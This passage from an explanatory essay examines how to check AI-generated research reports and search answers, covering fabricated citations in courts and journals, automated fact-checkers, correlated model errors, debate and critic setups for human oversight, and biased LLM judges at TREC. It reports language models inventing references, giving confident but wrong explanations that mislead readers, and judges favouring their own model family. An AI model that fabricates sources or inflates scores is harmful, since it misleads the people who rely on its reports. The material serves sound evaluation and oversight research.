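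The types of error in such collections are probably skewed as well. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations. One search can show that a case doesn't exist, but somebody has to read the judgment to discover that a brief misdescribes it. Misdescriptions may therefore be much more common than their share suggests.

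Trends are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and he doesn't regard invented citations as a major problem. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* provides some independent support for his view that models have improved. It describes an analysis, not peer reviewed, in which the newest models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist.

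But the quarterly counts may still grow. With the 117 cases so far in the fourth quarter, they total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only about 712 cases when 2026 began. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, Charlotin has since added more than 200 older cases, and he may find more from recent months.

Audits of scientific papers avoid part of the problem, because researchers can search a whole archive instead of waiting for complaints. Their counts of invented references still differ widely. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of PubMed Central by Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 invented references in papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for the same archive in August 2025 alone. Topaz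 and colleagues counted individual references that they could not find in any of four databases, and Topaz calls the result an underestimate, according to Rock-Torcivia's *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (2026). Zhao and colleagues extrapolated from the rise in unmatched titles, so anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate their figure.

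Zhao and colleagues also estimate something close to a miss rate. They traced 2,241 biology preprints containing unmatched references to the versions that journals later published, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Editors, reviewers and the authors themselves removed at most about 15%, some of them perhaps during ordinary rewriting. This measures what journals do, not what their reviewers could do if asked. Zhao and colleagues counted only references with titles that don't exist, so a reviewer who searched for each title online should have found nearly all of them.

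## Using a second model to help with the checking

A program can do the dull work of looking up every title in a reference list. Such help matters most with research agents, which run many searches, read the results and write a long report with citations. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that one of these reports may contain hundreds of claims and that a single hard claim can take hours to check. They spent over 400 expert-hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each. At that rate, a report with 300 claims would take one person about three weeks to check.

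Even specialists check claims badly without help. Huang and colleagues recruited researchers with PhD-level expertise, who asked questions in fields where they had published and chose the reports they felt most confident about. Among the claims to be checked, the team hid some that it already knew to be correct or incorrect, mostly real sentences it had altered to introduce an error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these test claims correctly.

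### Dividing up the work

A second model can start with the clerical work of splitting the report into claims and finding the relevant passage on each cited page. A person can then read each claim beside its passage and judge whether the passage supports it, so this step requires little trust in the model.

The model can then label each claim. *CompareDR* (2026), which evaluates research reports, gives its checking model useful instructions for this. The model must return two verdicts, one on whether the cited source supports the claim and one on whether the claim is true given all the evidence collected. It must not rely on its memory, treat a page it couldn't open as contradicting the claim, or excuse a bad citation because a better source supports the claim.

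Two examples from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of agents that write investment reports, show why both verdicts are needed. One report gave February 2024 as the date Britain's competition regulator closed its investigation of Amazon, but the government page it cited gave 3 November. Another gave $35 billion as the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys, which other sources confirm, but the page it cited had never existed. A single label of "unsupported" would cover both the wrong date and the correct price. Readers couldn't verify 10–20% of the claims in such reports from their citations.

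A checker that matches words or numbers will miss some errors. In an example from *Nomad* (2026), a report says that revenue grew by 15%, but the source it cites says that the number of users grew by 15%.

Once the model has labelled the claims, it can rank them for a person to review, starting with the doubtful claims that matter most to the decision. Huang and colleagues similarly selected claims for their experts by importance and risk. But any error that the model has confidently passed will end up at the bottom of the ranking, so a few of the passed claims, picked at random, are worth reading too. The person can also ask the model for the best case against a claim she is inclined to accept.

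### How accurate automatic checkers are

Huang and colleagues tested several checkers on 621 claims from research reports. They counted a claim as supported if the wider scientific literature backed it, so their labels reflect whether a claim is correct more than whether the cited source supports it. The middle two columns below are derived from their results.

| Checker and underlying model | Accuracy | Detection rate (derived) | False-alarm rate (derived) | Cost per claim |
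|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time, GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 77% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% | Not given |

The scores imply that about 61% of the claims were supported, or 613 of every 1,000. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 accepted 88.2% of the supported claims, or 541 of the 613. Since 85.7% of the claims it accepted were supported, it must have accepted about 631 in all. About 90 of those were unsupported, so it missed about 23% of the 387 unsupported claims.

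SAFE and GPT-Researcher fail in opposite ways. SAFE compares claims with short search extracts, and checkers of this kind often reject a claim when the search finds nothing. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that Huang and colleagues repurposed as a checker, and such agents tend to accept a source as evidence for a claim because it covers the same topic. DeepFact-Eval searches widely and then queries each document with detailed questions.

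The derived rates suggest that checking claims ten at a time nearly doubles the share of unsupported claims that get through, from 23% to 44%, although Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor. Suppose 45 of a report's 300 claims are wrong. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 would catch about 35 of them and wrongly flag about 30 correct claims, for $348. A person could then read the 65 flagged claims instead of all 300, but would miss about ten errors among the rest. The grouped version would cost $63 and miss about 20 errors.

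DeepFact-Eval's scores are probably too high, because it helped produce the labels that Huang and colleagues scored it against. Experts decided which of its corrections to accept, but the researchers acknowledge that repeated updates can fit the labels to a checker's tendencies. However, a checker built on a newer model than GPT-5 may well do better.

Comparing a statement with its cited page is easier. HallOumi, the checker in the medical audit by Agnoli and colleagues, agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements, and most of its mistakes came from being too strict. But the researchers treated a whole paragraph or bullet point as one statement, and passed it if at least half of its factual sentences had support. Under that rule, a paragraph can pass with a false sentence in it.

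### When the explanation is wrong

Many checkers explain their verdicts, which saves the reader time but can mislead her. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read a model's explanations caught fewer wrong answers than people who read the source. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* shows that the effect of an explanation depends heavily on whether it is right.

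The researchers gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which players write statements to fool one another. Some participants got ten passages from Wikipedia, some got an explanation from ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) based on the same passages, and some got no help. Accuracy was 73% with passages, 74% with explanations and 59% with no help. Participants took 2.53 minutes per claim with passages and 1.01 minutes with explanations.

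The next table divides the claims by whether ChatGPT's explanation gave the right verdict. It divides the results of the groups that didn't see the explanation in the same way, because the claims ChatGPT got wrong may have been harder for everyone.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
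| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation judged claims less accurately than people who had no help. In about 41% of the cases where people still judged correctly, they had noticed a contradiction in the explanation, such as a verdict of "false" followed by facts that showed the claim was true. Showing people both the explanation and the passages was not significantly better than showing the passages alone. With both, people took 2.7 minutes per claim.

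Showing people arguments both for and against a claim raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. People often chose the side that sounded more convincing, and ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a false claim. One such claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third on the all-time list for wins. ChatGPT's argument in favour repeated this, although the evidence put him fifth.

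GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a more accurate checker would make explanations more useful relative to passages. If the model's verdict is right with probability *q*, people's average accuracy is 0.87*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*) with explanations and 0.79*q* + 0.54(1 − *q*) with passages. Explanations give the higher average when *q* is above about 0.70. If the other rates stayed the same and the model were right 95% of the time, people would average 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. With explanations, they would still accept most of the model's remaining errors, so passages are still safer where one missed error does serious harm.

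### What another AI's agreement is worth

In the tracked-browsing experiment by Yazan and colleagues, asking another AI predicted accuracy, while opening more ordinary web pages did not. This seems to favour asking another AI, and the researchers suggest other AI tools as an alternative way to check.

People who generally used more AI sources did better than people who used fewer (*p* < .001), but a given person did no better on the questions where she used more sources than usual (*p* = .978). This suggests that the difference comes from the kind of people who consult several AIs, who may also be better at weighing conflicting answers. The comparison isn't conclusive, because someone who saves the second AI for questions she finds hard could benefit from it and still be no more accurate on those questions than her average.

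Consulting other AI sources predicted accuracy when the first chatbot was right, but made no detectable difference when it was wrong. One would expect this if the second AI usually gave the same answer as the first, since it would reassure people about right answers and leave wrong ones uncorrected.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. After adjustment for accuracy, being from the same company added only about two percentage points to a pair's agreement, so switching to another company's model may not help much.

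Polling many models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions had a correct answer from at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Including weaker models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

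*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, the average of their forecasts is worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. The three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasts by this formula, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

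A second model helps with checking to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. Suppose a report contains 50 wrong claims, and each of two models misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, which leaves two wrong claims. If they miss the same claims, the second model adds nothing, and ten remain. If the second misses 60% of the claims that the first missed, six remain.

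Following up every claim that either model flags also means dealing with both sets of false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 10% of right claims and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly flag 19%. Following up only the claims that both models flag would reduce this to 1%, but would catch only 64% of the wrong claims.

Shared training data is one likely reason for overlapping mistakes. Shared search results are another, since two models that read the same pages can copy the same error. Yazan and colleagues asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The most recent figures they found put Colombia second, but a Wikipedia article ranked Venezuela higher. Two chatbots that both rely on that article will agree on Venezuela. Missing evidence has a similar effect. In the ChatGPT experiment, 80.4% of explanations reached the right verdict when the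 retrieved passages contained all the evidence needed, compared with 67.6% when any was missing.

A second model is more useful if it gathers its own evidence. Huang and colleagues had checking agents review one another's verdicts and evidence, and the verdicts after review were more accurate than the reviewed agent's original ones. In at least one pairing, they were also more accurate than either agent's verdicts alone. The person can encourage this by withholding the first model's verdict and asking the second to search independently. If the two models agree, she should check whether they used different sources, since five articles that repeat one press release count as a single source.

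### Debate and criticism before a human judge

Showing the arguments for and against a claim once, side by side, is a very short form of debate. Researchers have tested longer debates as a way for people to judge answers they can't easily check.

In an early experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help judges who hadn't read the full text, but selected extracts from the text did.

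Letting the debaters reply to each other worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), people who had read a text argued for opposing answers and quoted from it. Judges who saw only the arguments and quotations chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they had a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate.

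These results apply only partly to search answers. The judges knew one of the options was right, and the debaters had the text that contained the answer. On the web, both sides may be wrong, or the decisive document may be missing. Quotations also help only if somebody confirms that they are real.

A critic model looks for faults in an answer without defending a rival one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported problems that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

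Huang and colleagues had specialists judge claims in research reports alone, then had an agent challenge the verdicts it disagreed with and present its evidence. The specialists changed a verdict only if they found the agent's case stronger than the existing one. Their accuracy on the test claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, and reached 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents. As disagreements became rarer, the specialists had fewer claims to review, down from 621 in the first round to 182 in the last. In a simulation where they reviewed only a random half of the disagreements, final accuracy was 85.3%.

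Some of the early rise to 80.4% could have come from a greater readiness to reject claims. Of the 143 test claims, 120 contained planted errors, so someone who rejected everything would have scored about 84%. Rejecting more claims could not alone have produced the final 90.9%, however. The specialists also looked at each disputed claim again, which may have helped regardless of what the agent argued.

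### When the pair beats the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairs did worse than the better partner on decision tasks, which include judging whether a claim is true, and had better results on tasks that involved creating content. They tended to beat the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

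The ChatGPT experiment fits this pattern. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, but people who read its explanations were right on only 74%. They would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict, because they rejected more correct verdicts than incorrect ones.

Huang and colleagues' specialists did better than that, although their first agent was more accurate than they were. These are the counts implied by the percentages for the 143 test claims:

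| First verdicts | Claims | Expert right after seeing the agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the expert right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The agent alone was right on 104 claims and the experts alone on 87, but together they were right on 115. They could improve on each other because they often made mistakes on different claims. Both were wrong on 16 claims, close to the 15 or so expected if their errors had been independent.

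When a person and a model make different mistakes, checking with the model helps only if the person can tell which of them is right. On the 63 claims where the experts and the agent disagreed, always siding with the agent would have given 40 right answers, while the experts reached 51. The experts had already formed a view and could compare their reasons with the agent's evidence, which may be why they were misled less often than the people who read ChatGPT's explanations. A person can do the same by writing down her own verdict on the claims that matter before she reads the model's.

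The expert and the agent corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong. When they agree, nothing prompts them to check again, so these errors can remain even if they review every disagreement carefully. The later agents searched more thoroughly and challenged some verdicts that the first agent had not.

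## Judging a whole service from a sample of its answers

A second model can help a person decide whether to rely on one report, but a hospital choosing a search assistant for its nurses has to judge thousands of answers that don't exist yet. To estimate the service's reliability, the hospital has to label its answers to a sample of questions and turn the labels into a score.

### A set of questions and a set of labels

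Search researchers have judged whole systems from samples of their answers since the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s. They build a test collection with a fixed set of documents, a list of information needs, and labels showing which documents are relevant to each need. Every system searches the same documents for the same needs, so researchers can compare their scores.

The labels cost the most. Nobody can read every document for every need, so TREC's assessors read a pool of the documents that the competing systems returned. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) reports the figures for one TREC task in 1999, which had 50 needs and 129 systems. Assessors spent over 700 hours on its pool of more than 86,000 documents, or roughly 30 seconds per document, at a cost of about $15,000.

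Generated answers need more labels than lists of documents do, because somebody has to judge whether an answer contains what it should and whether its citations support it. Even a well-organised evaluation can cover only a small share of the answers. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* reports that systems answered 105 needs, but human assessors judged the content of the answers for only 22 of them and the citations for only 17.

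The assessors chose the 22 needs they preferred, so the needs were not a random sample. The needs also came only indirectly from people with something to find out, because a language model had written them by combining clusters of related search queries. One reads, in part, "I'm interested in sports' societal impact, particularly concerning athlete compensation", which few people would type. The scores can still show which system handled these needs better, but they are weak evidence of how often any of the systems would fail a nurse.

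The hospital should therefore draw its questions at random from those its nurses actually ask. If it leaves out the badly worded ones, or the ones asked at three in the morning about an unfamiliar drug, the score will measure performance on easier questions than the service has to answer.

### Scoring the citations and the facts

TREC's assessors compare each sentence of an answer with the first document that sentence cites. Full support earns 1 point, partial support earns 0.5, and no support earns nothing. Citation precision is the total divided by the number of citations checked, and citation recall is the same total divided by the number of sentences.

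The invented answer about a child's bumped head, from the section on checking an answer against its sources, makes a convenient example.

| Sentence | Support from the page it cites | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A minor bump doesn't usually need a doctor | Partial | 0.5 |
| Use an ice pack and give paracetamol | Full | 1 |
| Keep your child awake | None: the page contains nothing about sleep | 0 |
| He can play rugby after a week | None: the page says three weeks | 0 |

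Precision and recall are both 1.5/4, or 0.375. If the service removes the useless link from the sentence about staying awake, precision rises to 1.5/3, or 0.5, although the answer is no better. Recall stays at 0.375. A company that advertises only its citation precision could raise the figure by citing less.

The points also don't distinguish a page that contradicts a sentence from one that doesn't address it. A hospital would probably want to count contradicted sentences separately, since they are more likely to be false.

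Neither score reflects the answer's omission of the warning signs of a serious injury. To measure omissions, evaluators list the facts that a good answer should contain, which TREC calls nuggets, and mark each as vital or merely useful. TREC's "strict vital recall" is the share of vital facts that an answer states in full. For the bumped head, the vital facts might be the warning signs, the helpline for parents who aren't sure, the need for an adult to watch the child for 24 hours, and the fact that a tired child can sleep. The answer contains none of these, so it scores zero, and the ice pack doesn't raise the score because it is useful but not vital.

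In TREC's most careful version, language models extracted the list of facts from relevant documents, and assessors then edited it. A fact missing from all of those documents could easily be missing from the list too.

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. According to the TREC overview, the entry with the highest citation precision on human labels (0.84) stated 6% of the vital facts, the lowest share among the 20 entries that people scored by hand. The entry that stated the most, 39%, had a citation precision of 0.36. The high-precision entry was called "no-llm-refined", which suggests that it copied text from documents instead of having a model write it. Copied sentences are usually faithful to their source but may not answer the question.

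An average of the two scores would hide this. The hospital has to decide which failure would do more harm on its wards, preferably before it sees any results.

### When assessors disagree

People who label the same documents for the same need often disagree. Faggioli and colleagues cite a 1998 comparison of two sets of human relevance labels with a kappa of 0.52, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. One assessor may accept a passing mention that another thinks is too thin to be useful.

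Ellen Voorhees, a researcher at NIST, found in 2000 that this mostly doesn't invalidate a score built on such labels. She ranked the same search systems using different sets of human labels and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Faggioli and colleagues report that she got a tau of 0.90, which means that about 95% of pairs kept their order.

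The rankings stay much the same from one assessor to another because a strict assessor is usually strict with every service. If she rejects passing mentions of bird flu, every service's score on that question falls, and the order changes only if one service returned more of them than the others. Over many questions and several assessors, the remaining differences tend to cancel out unless they are systematic, for example if all the assessors dislike the long answers that one service tends to give.

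Voorhees's finding applies to comparisons between systems but not to the scores themselves. Two assessors may agree on which of two services is better, while one accepts 92% of the better service's answers and the other accepts 80%. Either assessor will do if the hospital only wants to pick the better service. But if it has decided not to buy any service that gives more than 10% unsupported answers, this one passes with the first assessor and fails with the second. The hospital then needs a written standard for what counts as supported, and at least two people labelling some of the same answers to find out how differently they apply it.

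### Letting a model do the labelling

An automatic judge is a language model that labels results in place of a human assessor. It costs much less. In February 2023, Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel 10,828 question–passage pairs from a TREC task for $111.90, or about a cent each, compared with the 25 cents they cite for a human label on a similar task. A model also doesn't get bored, can work in many languages, and can judge each document without being influenced by the last one.

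GPT-3.5's labels agreed poorly with those of the TREC assessors, with a kappa of 0.26, half the kappa between the two sets of human labels. Even so, the system that ranked first on the human labels also ranked first on GPT-3.5's.

Later judges do better, including UMBRELA, a widely used method that prompts GPT-4o for relevance labels. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that on five years of TREC data, UMBRELA's kappa ranged from 0.42 to 0.50, and its rankings of systems on one standard score matched the human rankings with a tau of 0.85 to 0.95. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi, 2025) describes this as the usual pattern, with tau regularly above 0.9 and kappa at 0.40.

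These figures make a good case for using automatic judges to compare systems during development, when an engineer may want to test 50 versions in a week. Voorhees's argument applies here too, since mistakes on individual documents don't matter much if they affect all systems alike. At TREC 2025, the top two of 46 retrieval entries were the same whether the labels came from an ensemble of models or from people.

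But individual automatic labels are still poor. TREC also invited teams to submit automatic relevance labels for comparison with the assessors'. On a five-point scale, the best of 36 submissions matched the human label in 34% of cases, with a kappa of 0.21. Another matched in 32% of cases but had a kappa of 0.01, so it did about as well as chance. The agreement rates alone could make the two submissions look almost equally good.

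A high tau can also mislead, because it may mostly reflect the easy task of separating good systems from bad ones. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, cite an experiment in which tau dropped to about 0.51 when the researchers ranked only the 20 best systems, which means that roughly one pair in four was in the wrong order. A hospital that has narrowed its choice to the leading services has to make these close comparisons.

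### Inflated scores and wrong reasons

Automatic judges are often too generous. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four small open models gave yes-or-no relevance labels to passages from two TREC collections. In 19–45% of cases they called a passage relevant when the assessors had not, and in 2–11% they made the opposite mistake. Even when the meaning stayed the same, lengthening a passage with a low label tended to raise the label, and summarising a passage tended to lower its label.

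Larger models can have the same weakness. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the assessors of an earlier TREC task on generated answers. GPT-4o marked 21% of the passages irrelevant, while the assessors marked 37%. It also gave the top grade less often (3% against 9%), so it was too generous mainly in giving some credit to irrelevant passages.

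Yu and colleagues found that their models' confidence was no help in deciding which labels people should check. In the yes-or-no task, every model's average confidence was above 95% whether its labels were right or wrong. When the researchers asked which of two passages was better and then swapped their order, the models often chose the other passage, and in about three quarters of those cases their confidence was above 95% both times.

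Saha and colleagues describe a more promising method by Takehi and colleagues, which uses a small set of human labels to learn how much to trust the model's scores. This is consistent with the result from Yu and colleagues, who tested only the models' raw confidence.

Automatic judges can also be too strict. Saha and colleagues found that some models labelled too many documents relevant, but thought the larger and more modern ones "excessively conservative". On one of the collections that Faggioli and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 rejected just over half of a sample of relevant documents. The hospital therefore has to find out which way its judge errs on the hospital's questions before adjusting the judge's scores.

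The error can also differ between systems. At TREC 2025 an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, checked the same citations as the human assessors and gave nearly every entry a higher precision than they did. The overview concludes that it is a reliable substitute for people when ranking whole systems, and the rankings did match well overall. But here are two entries from one research group:

| Entry | Citation precision, human labels | Citation precision, GPT-OSS 120B |
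|---|---|---|
| gptr.nt_q4d4 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.49 | 0.80 |

The first entry did better by a clear margin when people labelled the answers, but the second did better when the model labelled them. With only 17 needs, some of the difference between the entries may be chance, but people and the model were labelling answers to the same needs. A team that relied on the model's labels would have chosen the entry that people thought was worse.

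A judge can also give the right label for the wrong reason. Saha and colleagues used a collection of Wikipedia articles in which assessors had highlighted exactly the text relevant to each of 120 needs. They asked models to extract the relevant text from the same articles. The extracts often differed considerably from the assessors' highlights, especially when the only useful passage was short and the article long, or when the useful text was scattered.

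A wrong reason doesn't affect the current score if the label is right, but later labels may be wrong, because a model that labels an article relevant without finding the relevant passage may be relying on something else, such as the general topic. For citations, a wrong reason casts doubt on the label itself, because nobody can confirm that a claim is supported without seeing the right passage.

### When the judge resembles the system

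A model that helps to produce answers and also judges them will tend to rate its own choices highly. Faggioli and colleagues call this circularity and warn that it could give a system that uses the model a perfect score. It could also penalise systems that work differently.

Meng and colleagues measured the effect with re-rankers, the models that reorder documents after a first search. They turned eight re-rankers into judges and had each one evaluate a plain keyword search and the same search followed by each of the eight re-rankers. Every judge tended to give its highest scores to its own re-ranker and to others in the same family. RankLLaMA-7B ranked itself first and the larger RankLLaMA-13B second, while RankLLaMA-13B ranked them the other way round. The two scored nearly the same on human labels from three TREC collections.

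The judges were also biased against other families. Some judges rated systems that used Rank1, a re-ranker that writes out its reasoning before it decides, only slightly higher than plain keyword search. Human labels put those systems well ahead of keyword search, but behind the others.

Yet the human labels may have been unfair to Rank1 too. On one collection, assessors had not seen about 15% of the passages that one version of Rank1 put in its top ten, because the older systems used to gather passages for labelling did not return them. Evaluators normally count unseen passages as irrelevant. A test collection can therefore favour systems similar to those used to build it, even when people did all the labelling.

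Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, add that language models now also write much of the text that search systems retrieve. One model could end up judging a similar model's search of documents that a third model wrote. The evidence that automatic judges favour text written by language models is weaker. Yu and colleagues cite research by Balog and others that found no general preference of this kind.

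Choosing a judge from a different model family than the service is a practical way to reduce the problem, but it doesn't remove it, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. It can also be hard to arrange. At TREC 2025, GPT-4.1 decided which facts the answers contained, and entries with names like "gpt41" had presumably used the same model to write their answers. The overview doesn't test whether this helped those entries.

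### Whose judgement counts

Some researchers object to automatic judges however well they perform. Ian Soboroff of NIST, whom Meng and colleagues quote, argues that asking a computer whether a document is relevant "is no different from using a computer to retrieve documents". Both are predictions of what a person would find relevant. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz likewise see no fundamental difference between a model that assesses relevance and one that re-ranks documents.

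If they are right, a judge good enough to evaluate search systems should do the searching itself. An evaluation that treats the judge's labels as the truth also can never show that a system is better than the judge, because the system's score goes down when it finds something useful that the judge fails to recognise.

Faggioli and colleagues consider the reply that the judge can be slower and more expensive than any service could afford to be, and can have information the service lacks, such as a list of the facts a good answer should contain. They answer that if people wrote the list, people are still essential, and that if a program collected the facts, a search system could presumably collect them too.

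They also put the objection more directly: "The primary concern is that LLMs are not people." Whether a document is relevant depends on what somebody needs, and a model has no need for the document. Farzi, who builds automatic judges, agrees that only people can make the final judgement of relevance.

This argument is strong for relevance but weaker for support. Whether a leaflet contains the words "three weeks" doesn't depend on anyone's needs, and a model that reads it correctly is right even if an assessor disagrees. Faggioli and colleagues point out that if human labels are the standard, a model that judges better than people will only appear to disagree with them.

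The real authority on relevance is the person who asked the question, so the argument also applies to TREC's own assessors, who were guessing what somebody else would want. In 2025, a model had written the needs, so there was no person whose wants they could guess.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a website to show users two answers from different search-based chatbots and let them vote for the better one. The dataset has over 24,000 conversations, with about 12,000 votes. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. They also generally preferred answers that cited community-driven platforms.

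A company that optimised its service for these votes could score well by adding links, whether or not the links were good. The votes are still useful, because a user knows better than any assessor whether an answer told her what she wanted to know, and she may have sound reasons for preferring other people's experiences to an encyclopedia article. But she can't tell whether the citations support the claims unless she opens them, and the browsing records show that people rarely do. The hospital should ask its nurses which answers were useful, and have somebody read the sources to check which were supported.

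### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

The hospital doesn't have to choose between a few careful human labels and thousands of doubtful automatic ones. Statisticians have a method for combining them, called prediction-powered inference. The automatic judge labels everything, people label a random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the judge's overall figure:

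estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

Suppose the hospital has collected 10,000 answers and the judge marks 92% of them as supported. Trained staff then label 400 of the answers, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's labels. The results are invented:

| | Staff: supported | Staff: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: supported | 340 | 28 | 368 |
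| Judge: unsupported | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Total | 348 | 52 | 400 |

The judge caught only 24 of the 52 answers that the staff marked as unsupported. It marked 92% of the sample as supported, compared with 87% for the staff. The judge looks better when measured by overall agreement. It matched the staff on 364 of the 400 answers, or 91%, and the kappa is 0.52, the same as for the two sets of human labels from 1998.

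In the formula, a supported answer counts as 1 and an unsupported one as 0. The human label minus the judge's label is −1 for the 28 answers that only the judge accepted, +1 for the eight that only the staff accepted, and 0 for the rest. The average difference is (8 − 28)/400 = −0.05, so the estimate is 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87, or 87%.

This equals the staff's own figure only because the judge marked the same percentage of answers as supported in the sample as in the whole collection. If it had marked 94% of the sample and 92% of the collection as supported, the sample would probably have contained slightly easier answers than usual, and the formula would have given 0.92 + (0.87 − 0.94), or 85%.

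The margin of error has two parts, one for the differences on the 400 answers and one for the judge's labels on all 10,000. The variance of the differences is 36/400 − 0.05², or 0.0875, and the variance of the judge's labels is 0.92 × 0.08, or 0.0736. With 95% confidence, the margins are:

- human and automatic labels together: 1.96 × √(0.0875/400 + 0.0736/10,000) = 2.9 points
- human labels alone: 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13/400) = 3.3 points

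The improvement from 3.3 to 2.9 points is modest. The staff could have achieved it by labelling about 500 answers instead of 400, so the judge's 10,000 labels saved them about 100 labels of their own. The greater benefit is not relying on the judge's labels alone, which would give 92% ± 0.5 points. That range looks precise but excludes the corrected estimate.

A consistent bias does little harm, because the formula subtracts it. Unpredictable errors in both directions widen the margin. If the judge had wrongly accepted 20 answers and wrongly rejected none, its acceptance rate would still have been five points too high, but the margin would have shrunk to 2.2 points. With 45 errors one way and 25 the other, the bias would again be five points, but the margin would be 4.1 points, wider than the staff could achieve alone. In that case the hospital should give the judge's labels less weight in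 the calculation or leave them out.

The correction works only if the 400 answers are a random sample of the 10,000. If staff pick out the interesting ones, they will correct the judge by the wrong amount. The answers should also come from separate questions. Failures tend to cluster within an answer, so the hospital would learn much less from 400 sentences taken from 20 long answers.

Each service also needs its own sample. GPT-OSS 120B overstated the citation precision of one TREC entry by 9 points and of another by 31, so a correction based on the first would have left the second's score far too high. A service needs a new sample when the company replaces the model behind it, which may happen without the hospital's knowledge.

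The corrected figure also depends on the accuracy of the staff's labels. It estimates what they would have found if they had labelled all 10,000 answers, including any mistakes they would have made. If they tend to skim long pages and mark claims as supported whenever the topic matches, the corrected figure will contain the same errors.

### When the sample contains no serious errors

The hospital can't tell from an average of 87% how often the service might seriously harm a patient. Suppose the staff read 300 randomly chosen answers and find none that could do so. The usual margin of error doesn't help, because with no harmful answers in the sample it comes out at zero, as if the service were certain never to give one.

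The rule of three gives a more sensible limit. After *n* random answers without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 answers. If a share *p* of all answers is harmful, the chance that 300 random answers contain none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. A rate much higher than that would probably have produced at least one harmful answer, but a slightly lower rate could have gone unseen.

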